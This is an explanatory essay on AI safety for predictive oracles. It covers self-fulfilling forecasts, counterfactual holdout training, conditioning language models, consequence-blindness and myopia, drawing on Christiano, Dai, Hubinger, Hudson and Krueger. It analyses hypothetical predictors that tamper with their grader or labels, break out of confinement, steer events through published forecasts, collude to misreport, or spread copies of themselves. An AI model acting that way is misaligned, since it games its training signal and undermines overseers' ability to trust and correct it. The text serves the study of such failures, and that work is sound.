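The difference between the first two goals came up when Alex Turner and Wei Dai discussed whether an oracle might attack its own grader. Dai at first thought that a technique for reliably producing a predictor that minimizes its true error would fully answer Turner's objection. In a later comment he decided that it would not, because such a predictor could also reduce its true error by changing the label to match its forecast. It would have to break out of its confinement to do this, which may be impossible, but the developers would still be running a system with a motive to try.

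Wei Dai concluded that developers need a predictor that minimizes its actual error "while pretending that it has no causal influence on the training label", even when it does. He called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and asked whether anyone could make training converge on it. His worry applies to predictors that search for ways to reduce an error. A predictor that works out what would happen if nobody read its forecast, and reports that, doesn't need to pretend, because an unread forecast has no effect. Whether training would favour this simpler kind is a separate question.

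Further training would not correct a predictor that broke into its grader. Paul Christiano noted in the same discussion that an oracle that gave itself a penalty of zero would stop being updated, and that the same is true of any other successful tampering with the training process.

An unpredictable draw rules out some of the behaviour in the table. A predictor that cannot tell whether people will read its forecast has to give the same answer in both cases. If it minimizes its true error across all its forecasts, it answers 0.936 and is penalized heavily when the forecast is withheld, so training moves it away from that answer. The same happens to a predictor of the actual world that settles on the higher of its two accurate answers. The goals that then fit the record most easily are to predict the unread world, to minimize the computed score, to minimize true error only on forecasts selected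 for training, and to pursue something else while forecasting well. For the bank, all of these goals lead to a forecast at or very close to 0.10, whether or not anyone reads it. They lead to different behaviour when the predictor finds a way to alter a label or learns that a particular forecast will certainly be read.

The same ambiguity arises outside forecasting. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study how to train a system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers cannot observe. They imagine an AI that answers questions about the weather from station reports. The developers can check its answers about temperature, rainfall and wind against the reports, but they have no measurement of sunshine. Even if their feedback is correct on everything they can check, the trained system could either report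 its beliefs about sunshine or give whatever answer its evaluators would judge to be true.

Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the training feedback is correct. The proof concerns systems that already act optimally under every change in conditions, so greater competence does not remove the problem. They state that their results also apply to non-agentic systems, so the theorem covers predictors.

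The same example also shows how a recorded outcome can differ from the true one. Suppose developers have been scoring a predictor's wind forecasts against the station's anemometer, which measures wind speed, and the instrument jams and shows "no wind" from then on. A predictor that learned to forecast the weather will go on forecasting wind, while one that learned to forecast the record will forecast none once it has information about the fault. Before the jam, the two would have given identical forecasts, and every label would have been correct.

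The theorem rules out only certainty. It does not give the probability that training produces the dishonest system, and it does not cover methods that inspect a system's internal workings. For holdout training, it means that an argument that the predictor is honest must rest on something besides correct labels.

### Whether careful credit assignment is enough

Credit assignment is how training traces a score back to the outputs responsible for it. One response to all these possibilities is that developers only need to get credit assignment right. The argument is that steering never improves a predictor's score under holdout training, so training never strengthens steering, and there is no reason to expect the predictor to acquire a complicated skill that has never been useful.

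Christiano, who took this view of grader hacking, also proposed a general test for unintended optimization in the comments on Wei Dai's post. He suggested asking whether the learning algorithm is more likely to produce a system with the worrying property than one without it. He was discussing systems that act to improve their later scores, but the test can also be applied to predictors that steer events through published forecasts. Under holdout training, the effects of a published forecast don't change any labels or lead to any updates, so the algorithm doesn't favour predictors whose forecasts have those effects.

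This is a strong argument against one route to influence-seeking, in which a predictor happens to make a forecast that changes an outcome, scores well, and gradually learns to do it again. Withholding prevents this kind of learning, which online scoring allows.

A capable enough predictor could work out without trial and error that some forecasts come true because people believe them. It could infer this from newspaper accounts of Joseph Granville's sell signal or a textbook description of a bank run, even if none of its own forecasts had ever come true this way. If it also had a goal that steering outcomes would serve, it could steer them successfully at its first opportunity.

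The reply shows only that a predictor could know how to steer, and an honest predictor may know that too. The reply succeeds only if the predictor also has the wrong kind of goal, and the credit-assignment argument makes it less obvious where such a goal would come from.

A predictor could learn to seek influence even if training never rewards it. When a property doesn't affect the penalty, gradient descent doesn't select for or against it. The property can also arise as a side effect of something useful. The maze agent that heads for red things was never rewarded for redness itself; it came to prefer red things because they led it to doors. Similarly, training that rewards accurate forecasts could produce a predictor that wants its forecasts to be accurate, which would give it a reason to make events more predictable.

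The goal could also be present before holdout training begins. A developer would probably start from a language model already trained on human writing. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that a system trained to imitate what people write will also imitate human drives. People often make predictions in order to persuade, so the model could pick up that tendency too. Holdout training would then need to remove it, and can do so only to the extent that the tendency distorts withheld forecasts enough to matter.

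Which side has the better case therefore depends on how common influence-seeking goals are among the predictors training could produce. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous predictors are very rare if their conditions on training hold, because serious harm would require coordinated errors across many questions. One such pattern would be to shift many forecasts by 0.02 each, and each shift would add 0.0004 to the expected loss.

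## Counterfactual oracles in the work on conditioning predictive models

Holdout training requires developers to withhold real forecasts and wait to see what happens. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues considered another method, in which developers describe a world where nobody reads the forecasts to an already trained language model and ask it to predict what happens there. The other two remedies they examined for self-fulfilling forecasts were asking only about the past and building a predictor that ignores its own influence.

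### Choosing what a language model predicts

Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection, most of it from the internet. Hubinger and colleagues compare this collection to camera footage. Events in the world affect what people write, and the software that gathers and filters web pages determines which of that writing reaches the model. To predict the text well, a model needs some representation of the world that shaped it. They therefore propose treating a language model as a predictor of observations and getting useful work from it by choosing the observations it starts from.

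"Conditioning Predictive Models" treats a prompt as an observation and the model's output as a prediction of what else one would observe in a world that contained it. The paper calls this conditioning. If the prompt shows a researcher starting a project and the user wants the results a year later, the model has to estimate what the researcher did in between. Observations also carry information about earlier events. For example, if someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was almost certainly there yesterday.

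Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it produced a text explaining that there is no single solution. When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the title (ARC is the Alignment Research Center), it produced the opening of a supposed full solution. They could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt or only an imitation of what such a report would look like.

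The same difficulty affects every prompt, because a prompt can specify only what is observed. A user can ask about a world in which a camera shows a diamond in a vault, but the diamond may not be there, because a thief could have put a screen in front of the lens. Hubinger and colleagues call a condition on what the camera shows an observation conditional. A model asked for research better than people usually write may predict what an AI would write, and that AI might be trying to deceive its readers. Chess offers a comparison, since an exceptionally strong game was the work of exceptional human players in 1990 but almost certainly the work of a machine by 2022. Hubinger and colleagues would therefore choose prompts for which humans remain the most likely authors. They assume that training has produced a model that only predicts, and they consider this easier to achieve than other training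 goals.

### Training on unread forecasts and asking for them

Holdout training and prompting can both elicit a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. In holdout training, some forecasts do go unread, and the outcomes correct the predictor when it is wrong. When a user tells a finished model that nobody will read its answer, the answer can't be checked this way because the user reads it. The result depends on how the model generalizes, since historical text contains no cases in which the model's own forecasts had an effect.

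The model may also not treat the prompt as genuine. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if a prompt describes something improbable enough, the likeliest explanation is that somebody wrote it to get a hypothetical prediction. A model that reasons this way could treat the statement "nobody will read this" as good evidence that somebody will read its output. They doubt that users could disguise prompts well enough to prevent this. They hope, and think it quite plausible, that a model can instead recognize a prompt and still predict what would follow if its contents were genuine. Companies also have a commercial reason to solve the problem, because a model that only guesses how a prompt would continue isn't very useful.

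Informal tests suggest that such conditions could be unreliable in early models. Hubinger and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. But it could also reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snowy weather in New York in July. They took these results as weak evidence that the model treated text from the future as fiction. A date in the prompt therefore did not guarantee a forecast about that date, though newer models may do better.

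Holdout training can also fail to produce labels from a world where nobody has read a forecast. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023), by Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, who also co-wrote the conditioning paper, describes one way this could happen. People will ask the same question again in different words. Suppose they ask about a bank in three ways, and the developer withholds each answer independently with a one in 20 chance. When she withholds one answer, there is only a one in 400 chance that she also withholds the other two. In the other 399 cases, depositors have read at least one forecast about the bank, and the label reflects their reaction. The developer could fix this by making one draw for each event instead of one for each question, provided she can recognize which questions concern the same event.

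### Committing to ignore the forecast

The simplest way to ask a predictor what would happen if nobody read its forecast is to specify that people ignore the predictor. Hubinger and colleagues reject this because people who have a powerful predictor are unlikely to ignore it. The most likely explanation for their ignoring it might be that a deceptive AI has already taken over, in which case the model's output could include whatever it predicts that AI would write.

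*Conditioning Predictive Models* favours using a random draw. People commit in advance to ignoring the predictor's output if a random number generator, ideally a quantum one, gives a certain result. They actually make this commitment, or are at least willing to, and the predictor knows it. They then ask the predictor about a world in which the generator gave that result. Keeping the commitment would not be strange behaviour in that world, and no deceptive AI could influence a truly random draw.

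But the user can only specify what the generator reported. A deceptive AI might have hacked the generator, or tricked people into using one that was not random, and these explanations become more likely as the specified result becomes rarer. Suppose the model initially assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance that a hidden AI controls the generator and would always make it report "ignore". If d is that initial chance and r is the chance that a truly random generator reports "ignore", then by Bayes' rule the chance of a hidden AI after the report is d / (d + (1 − d)r).

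| Chance of "ignore" from an honest generator | Chance of a hidden AI, given "ignore" |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.02% |
| 1 in 20 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% |

The starting figure is invented, but the comparison shows that the result depends heavily on how rare the draw is. With one draw in 20, the honest explanation is still by far the most likely. With a draw as rare as Paul Christiano's biased coin, which lands heads once in 100,000 flips, the model would mostly be predicting a world controlled by a hidden AI. If each forecast has its own one-in-20 draw, the probability of ignoring five in a row is 1 in 3.2 million, which raises the chance of a hidden AI to 99.7 percent. A single draw covering all five would keep it at 0.2 percent. Ordinary holdout training avoids the problem because the predictor gives its forecast before the draw and isn't asked to explain a rare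 result.

A simulation could also explain a lucky draw. An improbable result is certain to occur in a simulation designed to contain it, so the same arithmetic applies. The model might therefore predict that whoever runs the simulation is about to change something. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that people in the predicted world would see the draw. If it convinced them that they were living in a simulation, they might behave differently from real people, and the forecast would describe that behaviour.

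### Why ignoring one predictor may not be enough

Hubinger and colleagues consider other predictors a more serious problem than suspicious draws. Even if everyone ignores a model's output, another model might predict that output and publish a forecast based on it. The first model's output would then still affect the event.

Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle forecasts as if nobody will read its own forecast but people will read the other's. The same setup can cause a panic at the bank that fails with probability 0.35 if nobody reads a forecast and 0.98 after a published forecast of 0.3 or more. If one oracle forecasts 0.35, the other predicts the resulting panic and forecasts 0.98, so the first must also forecast 0.98. Each forecast is then correct given the other, although neither oracle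 chose its forecast to cause a panic.

For this reason Hubinger and colleagues are "generally pessimistic" about asking a model to suppose that people ignore its output. They are somewhat more hopeful about specifying a world that contains no powerful AI systems, which is a stricter condition than they use elsewhere in the paper, where excluding malign systems is enough. Since nobody can specify the absence of AI directly, the user has to supply observations that make it likely, such as a disaster that destroys chip factories, a sharp rise in the price of computing, or even a nuclear war that some safety researchers survive. The event has to hold back AI without being too unlikely itself.

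No such event can rule out that a malign AI already exists and is faking the evidence. The probability the model assigns to this limits how unlikely a prompt can safely be. If the user specifies an event less probable than that, the most likely explanation is that the hidden AI arranged it. Hubinger and colleagues warned that the probability could be high by the time anyone builds a sufficiently powerful predictor, partly because the model would be unsure what other laboratories had already built. Developers cannot choose this limit, since it depends on the model's beliefs.

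A world without AI may also be too different from the real one to answer the user's question. Rubi and Johannes think it might still yield useful research on AI safety, but not good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI. It is also hard to say what such a world must exclude. If only one oracle is missing, people who need an answer may build another. Excluding every oracle requires deciding whether trading programs count, because they can also make their own predictions come true. Human traders can do the same by inflating an asset bubble.

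A commenter on *Underspecification of Oracle AI* proposed a world where oracles exist but, as if by a law of nature, nobody can ever read their predictions. People there would have no reason to build a second oracle, and their world would otherwise resemble ours. Another commenter replied that people who couldn't get an answer from one oracle would build another that works. This objection applies only if other oracles can be read. But nobody can produce a training example from a world where every oracle is unreadable, because a developer can withhold only her own forecasts.

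Rubi and Johannes suggest replacing the oracle with a simple one that always gives fixed probabilities, and asking what would happen if people read those. This keeps the predicted world close to the real one and leaves the oracle no way to influence it. But someone other than the oracle has to choose the probabilities, since leaving the choice to the oracle would bring back the original problem. The forecast also depends on that choice. For the bank above, it is 0.35 if the stand-in publishes 0.1 and 0.98 if it publishes 0.5.

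### Asking about the past

Hubinger and colleagues also consider using predictors only for events in the predictors' past, because a forecast cannot change what has already happened. The predictor has to correctly place itself after those events, or it might treat its forecast as able to affect them.

One option is to ask only about the period between the last text in the training data and the time the model is finished. The training data doesn't show how events in that period turned out, and the developer can check the model's answers against the record. But the period may be short, and the method can't answer questions about the future, such as whether a bank will fail next year. The other option is to train on all available data and ask about a past that did not happen. For example, a user might ask a model trained on text up to 2022 how research would have proceeded after a nuclear war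 in 2020. Hubinger and colleagues find this option very promising if the model generalizes well, because it allows long imagined histories without AI. But the training data also shows that no such war took place, so the model could treat the prompt as fiction or as a record falsified by a deceptive AI.

The model's own existence gives it further evidence about how history turned out, even in the gap. A model may be able to infer roughly how large it is, how it works and how much data it was trained on. It could then assume that every history must lead to its creation. If the user specifies an earthquake that destroys the chip factories, the model might predict a recovery just quick enough for its developers to build it anyway. The predicted world would then contain a powerful AI, which the user was trying to exclude. The model's completion date may also vary between hypothetical histories,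 so it could appear in the predicted world earlier than it did in reality.

Hubinger and colleagues think this failure might be tolerable, because the resulting forecasts might fulfill themselves only in the imagined world. But a forecast that would fulfill itself in many different worlds could still be dangerous in the real one.

Asking about the past also doesn't rule out what Hubinger and colleagues call acausal influence. A predictor reasons acausally when it treats its forecast as evidence about what similar machines forecast, even where it cannot affect them. If the past contains models trained in a similar way, the predictor may expect them to have given the same answer it gives. It could then choose an answer that would have been self-fulfilling when they gave it. This is another reason Hubinger and colleagues want to exclude all powerful AI systems from the predicted world, not only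 the model itself.

### Making a predictor blind to its own influence

Both remedies so far keep the forecast from influencing the outcome. Hubinger and colleagues would ideally like a predictor that ignores its influence even when it has some. Rubi and Johannes call such a predictor consequence-blind. It would not need a carefully chosen prompt, because it would never choose a forecast for its effects.

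The idea is easy to state for one forecast and one reader, but a forecast can affect its own accuracy in many other ways. Other AI systems may predict it and act on their predictions. It may be evidence about what copies of the predictor will say. It can also change how many questions people ask, and which ones, and so affect the accuracy of later forecasts. Hubinger and colleagues present these only as examples, since nobody has a complete list. A developer cannot easily test whether a predictor ignores effects that she has not thought of.

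One possible definition of consequence-blindness comes from decision theory, the study of rules for choosing given one's beliefs. An agent following causal decision theory considers only what its choice would cause, so it ignores acausal influence. A "lonely" version also ignores effects that pass through other agents. Because a forecast affects the world through the people and machines that use it, Rubi and Johannes treat consequence-blindness as equivalent to lonely causal decision theory.

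This definition does not give developers a way to train the property. Rubi and Johannes say that a predictor blind to both causal and acausal influence is unlikely to arise by default, and that they don't know how to make it more likely. Hubinger and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to control which decision theory a model learns, and they are not sure that decision theory is the right way to describe a predictor. Training updates that treat the outcome as fixed do not produce the property either, because they lead to self-fulfilling forecasts, as Treutlein and Hudson also conclude in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*.

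### Counterfactual and consequence-blind predictors

Holdout training aims to produce a counterfactual predictor, one that forecasts a world in which its forecast has no influence. Such a predictor need not be consequence-blind. Rubi and Johannes give the example of a person asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The person knows the fight is fictional and that no answer could affect it, but may still choose the answer that will most impress their friends. Similarly, a predictor could forecast a hypothetical world while choosing its words for their effect on the real one.

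The two properties can occur in any combination. The table applies them to the bank that fails with probability 0.10, or 0.98 if a published forecast of 0.3 or more starts a panic.

| World the predictor forecasts | Considers its own effect | Ignores its own effect |
|---|---|---|
| The actual world | 0.98 if it maximizes its score, because a near-certain failure is easier to predict | Depends on what it assumes people will read |
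| A world where nobody reads the forecast | 0.10, unless it has a use for a different answer | 0.10 |

A predictor that forecasts the actual world while ignoring its own effect must still assume something about what the newspaper will print. Suppose it treats figures of 0.05 and 0.50 as equally likely. It then forecasts a failure probability of 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.54, and publishing that forecast starts the panic. A poor assumption about its own output was enough to cause the panic, even though the predictor did not seek it.

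Rubi and Johannes also distinguish two ways to build a counterfactual predictor. The first puts the hypothetical world in the predictor's objective. Its world model (its internal picture of reality) correctly includes people reading its forecasts, but its objective is to be accurate about a world in which they don't. The second puts the hypothetical world in the world model. The predictor's objective is to describe reality, but its world model wrongly represents nobody as reading its forecasts. Holdout training is a fairly direct way to create a counterfactual objective. Creating the false world model would require developers either to find and remove the predictor's knowledge of itself or to censor its training data. Censorship could fail because the predictor might infer its own existence from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions".

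Despite the difficulty, Rubi and Johannes consider the false belief safer, because a predictor that is unaware of its influence cannot plan to use it. They also worry that training on hypothetical outcomes that nobody can check may favour a simplified picture of the hypothetical world that is easier to predict but less accurate. This worry applies more to worlds without oracles than to holdout training, where forecasts are withheld and the real outcomes can be observed.

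False beliefs carry their own risks. *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019) discusses a predictor whose world model might include a machine called the Predict-O-Matic without identifying that machine as itself. If the predictor also believes that the machine's forecasts nearly always come true, it may look for a future in which the machine makes a forecast and that forecast comes true. This leads to self-fulfilling forecasts even without self-knowledge. A commenter on *Underspecification of Oracle AI* disliked impaired reasoning more generally because it seemed unnatural and likely to break, and preferred to give a fully informed system an unusual objective.

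### Whether blindness accounts for all of the safety

Rubi and Johannes claim that forecasting a hypothetical world makes an oracle safer "exactly insofar as it introduces consequence-blindness". When they compare consequence-blindness with the counterfactual property, they describe a consequence-blind oracle as one that either doesn't know it exists in the real world or doesn't know that its choice of forecast has any influence. Under this definition, the claim is too strong. A predictor might understand bank runs and know that depositors will read its forecast, yet aim only to report the chance that the bank would fail if nobody read it. If that chance is 0.10, it has no reason to forecast anything else. This predictor is fully aware of its influence, but it is still safer than an oracle that publishes 0.98 to improve its score.

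Elsewhere they use a looser definition, under which a consequence-blind oracle may know about its influence as long as it ignores that influence when choosing a forecast. The same predictor then counts as blind, and their claim is much more plausible. This definition also fits the person who answers the Harry Potter question to impress friends, since the fictional subject does nothing to restrain that motive.

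Even so, "exactly" is too strong, because a counterfactual objective can restrain a predictor that does consider its influence. Suppose a predictor wants to be accurate about the world where no one reads its forecast, but also slightly prefers that the bank fail, enough to accept an extra Brier penalty of 0.01 to cause a run. If depositors run at a published forecast of 0.12, raising the forecast from 0.10 adds only 0.0004 to its expected penalty, so the predictor will raise it. If they run only at 0.30, raising it adds 0.04, so the predictor won't. An oracle that maximizes its score in the actual world would start the run in both cases, even with no preference about the bank, because the run improves its score. The counterfactual objective therefore removes one motive for steering and penalizes acting on others, but it offers little protection when a small change in the forecast is enough.

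### Hudson's later doubts about training without influence

In a later post, *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* (2024), Hudson discussed pre-training and doubted that training only on data the predictor cannot affect could create incentives that generalize correctly to cases where it can. For historical text, this restates the point that the data contains no evidence about influence. The objection applies less to withheld forecasts, as long as the predictor cannot tell which forecasts people will see.

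Hudson suggested adding cases in which forecasts affect only simple AI decision-makers in a controlled setting. Developers could then train a predictor not to exploit its influence, provided it is myopic, meaning that it optimizes only for the accuracy of its current forecast. The predictor might learn to avoid exploiting its influence only in those settings, though he thought this would be a somewhat unnatural way for it to generalize.

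The main proposal in the post changes the scoring rule instead. Suppose a regulator has two plans for rescuing a bank. Plan A would succeed with probability 0.5 and plan B with probability 0.2. The regulator asks a predictor about both, chooses the plan with the higher forecast, and scores that forecast with the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the predictor is honest, the regulator chooses plan A and the expected score is −0.69. If the predictor reports 0.1 for plan A and is honest about plan B, the regulator chooses plan B and the expected score rises to −0.50, because plan B's probable failure is easier to predict. The regulator never tries plan A, so it can't discover that the forecast for plan A was false.

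Hudson's solution is to ask two predictors with the same beliefs and score each by how much it outscores the other. The regulator judges each plan by the higher of its two forecasts. If a dishonest predictor reports 0.1 for plan A and an honest one reports 0.5, the regulator chooses plan A. The dishonest predictor's expected score is then −1.20 and the honest one's is −0.69, so the dishonest predictor loses by 0.51. Neither predictor gains from steering the regulator towards a plan whose outcome is easier to predict, because that would improve both scores equally.

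Unlike holdout training, this method lets people read and act on every scored forecast. It also covers policy questions, which holdout training often cannot. But Hudson's results require the predictors to have the same beliefs, and he became sceptical that any scoring rule could ensure honesty when each predictor has private information. Using two copies of one model might help, but only if each copy treats the other's forecast as outside its control. Hudson says that ensuring this remains an open problem.

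Joint scoring, like withholding, removes a reward for steering but doesn't determine the predictors' preferences. A commenter on the post noted that other incentives could remain if a predictor had preferences about the world. For example, two copies that both preferred plan B could each report 0.1 for plan A. The regulator would then choose plan B and their scores would tie, although either copy could have outscored the other by 0.51 by reporting honestly.

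## Whether a predictor learns to care about more than one forecast

Holdout training prevents a forecast from affecting its own label. But a forecast published today can still change which questions people ask the predictor tomorrow, or how hard those questions are to answer, even if the later forecasts don't affect their own labels either.

A myopic predictor optimizes only the score of its current forecast. A non-myopic, or farsighted, predictor also optimizes the scores of its other forecasts, so it may do worse on one to do better on the rest.

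### Giving up accuracy now for easier questions later

Suppose a bank has a 10 percent chance of failing, and a published forecast of 12 percent would start a run. After the run, the government guarantees all deposits. This lowers the chance of failure from 10 percent to 1 percent for each of the next 100 banks that people ask about. An honest forecast for one of those banks has an expected Brier penalty of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, compared with 0.09 without the guarantee.

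The developer withholds one forecast in 20. Raising the first forecast from 0.10 to 0.12 adds 0.0004 to its penalty if she withholds it, an expected increase of 0.00002. If she publishes it, the guarantee takes 0.0801 off the penalty for each of the roughly five later forecasts that she withholds. The expected reduction is 0.95 × 5 × 0.0801, or about 0.38, which is roughly 19,000 times the expected increase.

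Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the forecasts in order, and let Yₜ be the outcome of question t. The predictor's total score under holdout training is then

e × Σ E[S(pₜ, Yₜ(unread, p₁, …, pₜ₋₁))]

where "unread" refers to forecast t alone. Withholding removes each forecast from its own outcome, but the earlier forecasts remain as possible causes. A predictor that maximizes the whole sum therefore has a motive to steer events, while one that maximizes each term separately does not.

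Farsighted predictors could have different goals. Rubi and Johannes point out that a predictor that maximizes its total accuracy would benefit from a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimizes its total inaccuracy would do better if people stopped asking. Both could have a perfect training record. Rubi and Johannes add that counterfactual oracles could have either goal.

A predictor could also try to improve forecasts it has already made. Rubi and Johannes distinguish between a predictor that aims for forecasts that are accurate given what it knows at the time and one that aims for forecasts that look accurate once the event is over. Suppose the second kind of predictor gave a bank a high chance of failing, and the developer withheld that forecast. If someone asks about the same bank a week later, the predictor could publish a figure that starts a run and makes the earlier forecast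 come true.

### Why gradient training gives no credit for foresight

Demski (2019), in *Partial Agency*, considers a neural network that could take a small loss on one question to make a later question much easier. Gradient training updates the network on each question using only that question's loss. The small loss on the first question therefore weakens whatever part of the network caused it. The large gain on the later question strengthens the parts that answered it well, which may not be the parts that made it easy. Demski compares the parts that benefit without taking the earlier loss to parasites. Over time, they can displace the parts that make later questions easier.

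In the bank example, an update on the first bank moves its forecast from 0.12 back towards 0.10, and updates on the later banks move their forecasts towards 0.01. None of these updates connects the first forecast to the later ones, though reinforcement learning over several steps does.

Demski allows for exceptions. The same part of the network might happen both to make the later question easy and to exploit it, although he considers this fragile. A more serious exception is a system that uses its own objective to search for outputs. One coherent structure then produces all the forecasts, and other parts of the network lack the information to exploit its strategy, so every update may strengthen it. Such a system could also give myopic answers throughout training while having less myopic goals.

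Wei Dai noted in the comments on *Partial Agency* that a myopic predictor could still tamper with the current label or grader. Demski agreed, and took up some of the issues from the comments in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, an informal story about oracle AI. A commenter on Dai's own post suggested that a predictor that cares only about its current penalty might try to get many copies of itself running in favourable conditions, such as on very reliable hardware, so that it would probably be one of them.

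### Dai and Hubinger on farsighted systems

Wei Dai had made a similar argument to Demski in the comments on his post about counterfactual oracles. If a predictor learns online by gradient descent, each update should move it away from parameters that raise the current penalty but lower future ones.

Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, proposed calling the problem "non-myopia" and distinguished two causes. If developers use a method that explicitly rewards performance across episodes, they have chosen the wrong training objective. If they use ordinary training and get a farsighted system anyway, inner alignment has failed. He found the second quite plausible, because farsighted systems might be simpler, more natural, or easier for training to find.

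Dai asked whether this meant that farsighted systems could be local optima, where any small change to their parameters would worsen the current score. Training that started near such a system could get stuck there. On reflection he thought this unlikely, because a farsighted system would probably have parameters that control how far ahead it looks, such as a discount rate, which sets how much less it values later results. He reasoned that making the system slightly more myopic would improve its current score, so gradient descent would continue until it was fully myopic.

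Hubinger replied that current reinforcement learning does not work this way. The discount rate applies between the steps of an episode, and training stops counting rewards when the episode ends, so there is no discount rate between episodes for training to adjust. A system that has learned to value later steps might naturally keep valuing steps beyond the end of an episode, especially in the real world, where its actions in one episode can affect the next. Dai answered that he was thinking of an oracle trained by supervised learning, where an episode need not have any steps.

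Dai has the better argument for a predictor that has only ever learned from single forecasts, because it has no foresight within an episode that it could extend to later ones. Hubinger's concern applies more to a predictor built on a language model that developers have trained to plan over many steps. Such a model has learned to accept lower rewards early in a task to get higher ones later, and could do the same across a series of forecasts.

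Dai's argument also requires farsightedness to worsen a predictor's performance during training. It doesn't on historical data, where no forecast can change a later question. Rubi and Johannes think it reasonable to hope for myopia by default there, but they say that nobody can guarantee it or check for it with current methods. Holdout training is better because it includes live questions, on which a farsighted predictor may give up accuracy. But the predictor loses very little accuracy by making a small nudge, and none while it waits for a better opportunity.

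### How persistence can be selected without a score

A commenter named Ofer described a training method that produces farsighted systems even though it examines only one episode at a time. After each episode, the method leaves the system unchanged if it achieved its goal and replaces all its parameters with random ones if it failed. Ofer argued that after a very long time, this should produce a system that succeeds in every future episode, if such a system exists.

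Suppose an honest system succeeds in 90 percent of episodes. A farsighted system forecasts no better, but it succeeds in 99 percent because it uses its published forecasts to keep later questions easy. A system that fails with probability f in each episode lasts 1/f episodes on average, so the honest system lasts 10 and the farsighted one lasts 100. The table assumes that one random draw in 1,000 produces the farsighted system and the rest produce honest ones.

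| Success rate of the farsighted system | Average number of episodes it lasts | Share of all episodes in which it is running |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (no advantage) | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 50% |

The method checks only the episode that has just ended and never rewards a system for remaining in place. But systems remain in place longer if they make their own future successes likely.

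Paul Christiano replied that this method isn't really episodic, since it optimizes total performance and essentially ignores the boundaries between episodes. Dai said this wasn't obvious to him and he had needed to simulate the method in his head. Christiano added that the method clearly fails his general test for unintended optimization, because any system that persists for long must act in ways that lead to success in later episodes. He saw no obvious mechanism like this in normal reinforcement learning, and said most algorithms in use are known to converge, at least roughly, to optimizing each episode separately.

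Ofer later withdrew the argument as applied to gradient descent, though he thought it might still hold for evolutionary algorithms, which keep some systems and discard others. The argument also depends on which system benefits from the steering. If the questions stay easy after the farsighted system has failed, its replacement gets easy questions too, so steering gives the farsighted system less of an advantage.

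### Choosing versions by their live record

Developers are unlikely to scramble a network after every mistake, but they do compare versions of a model, such as checkpoints (copies of the network's parameters saved during training), and keep the best. Suppose a developer trains only on withheld forecasts, then gives several checkpoints their own customers, each in a separate market. After a year, she keeps the checkpoint with the lowest average penalty on its withheld forecasts.

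If one checkpoint's published forecasts caused a bank run that led to a deposit guarantee in its market, its later forecasts have an average penalty of about 0.01, compared with 0.09 for an honest checkpoint in a market without a guarantee. The developer will keep the checkpoint that caused the run, although it is no better at forecasting. Her choice therefore selects for steering, even though all the labels are clean and no gradient update rewarded steering.

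She can largely avoid this by testing every checkpoint on the same questions. They then all benefit equally from a guarantee, and the one that distorts its forecasts falls behind by however much accuracy it loses to the distortions. Questions about events that were over before any of the checkpoints existed would work too. Choosing by subscriptions or customer satisfaction would be worse, because a checkpoint could improve these by influencing customers, without forecasting well.

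Choosing once among a few checkpoints is a weak form of selection. If one checkpoint in 1,000 tends to steer, a set of 20 will include one only about 2 percent of the time. Repeated selection with copying is much stronger. Suppose a developer maintains 1,000 versions and in each round overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. If one version and all its copies always rank in the best fifth, there will be 256 of them after eight rounds. The safety argument made by Bengio and colleagues requires that there be no selection for such effects.

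### An early experiment with population-based training

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this kind of selection on very small learners. They call an incentive hidden when a learner behaves as if it were absent, and they tested whether switching to population-based training could reveal it. This method trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate.

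In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers and receives a penalty equal to its squared error. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current penalty on average, but makes the next round's first number fully predictable. The labels are clean in the sense that no prediction can affect the numbers used to score it.

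In the second test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's by 1. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to value only its current reward, so a myopic learner should defect.

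The gradient-trained learners almost never showed farsighted behaviour in either test without population-based training, but they often did when it was used with large populations. Shorter intervals between rounds of copying also made this behaviour more common, because selection happened more often.

The effect appeared even when selection was based on the reward from a single round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this is because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, and so receives the benefit of that earlier cooperation. If one learner among many cooperators switches to defecting, it earns 0.5 once and then −0.5 in each later round, while the others earn 0. Selection then tends to remove it. As in Ofer's example, selecting on current performance favours systems whose past behaviour has made their current task easier.

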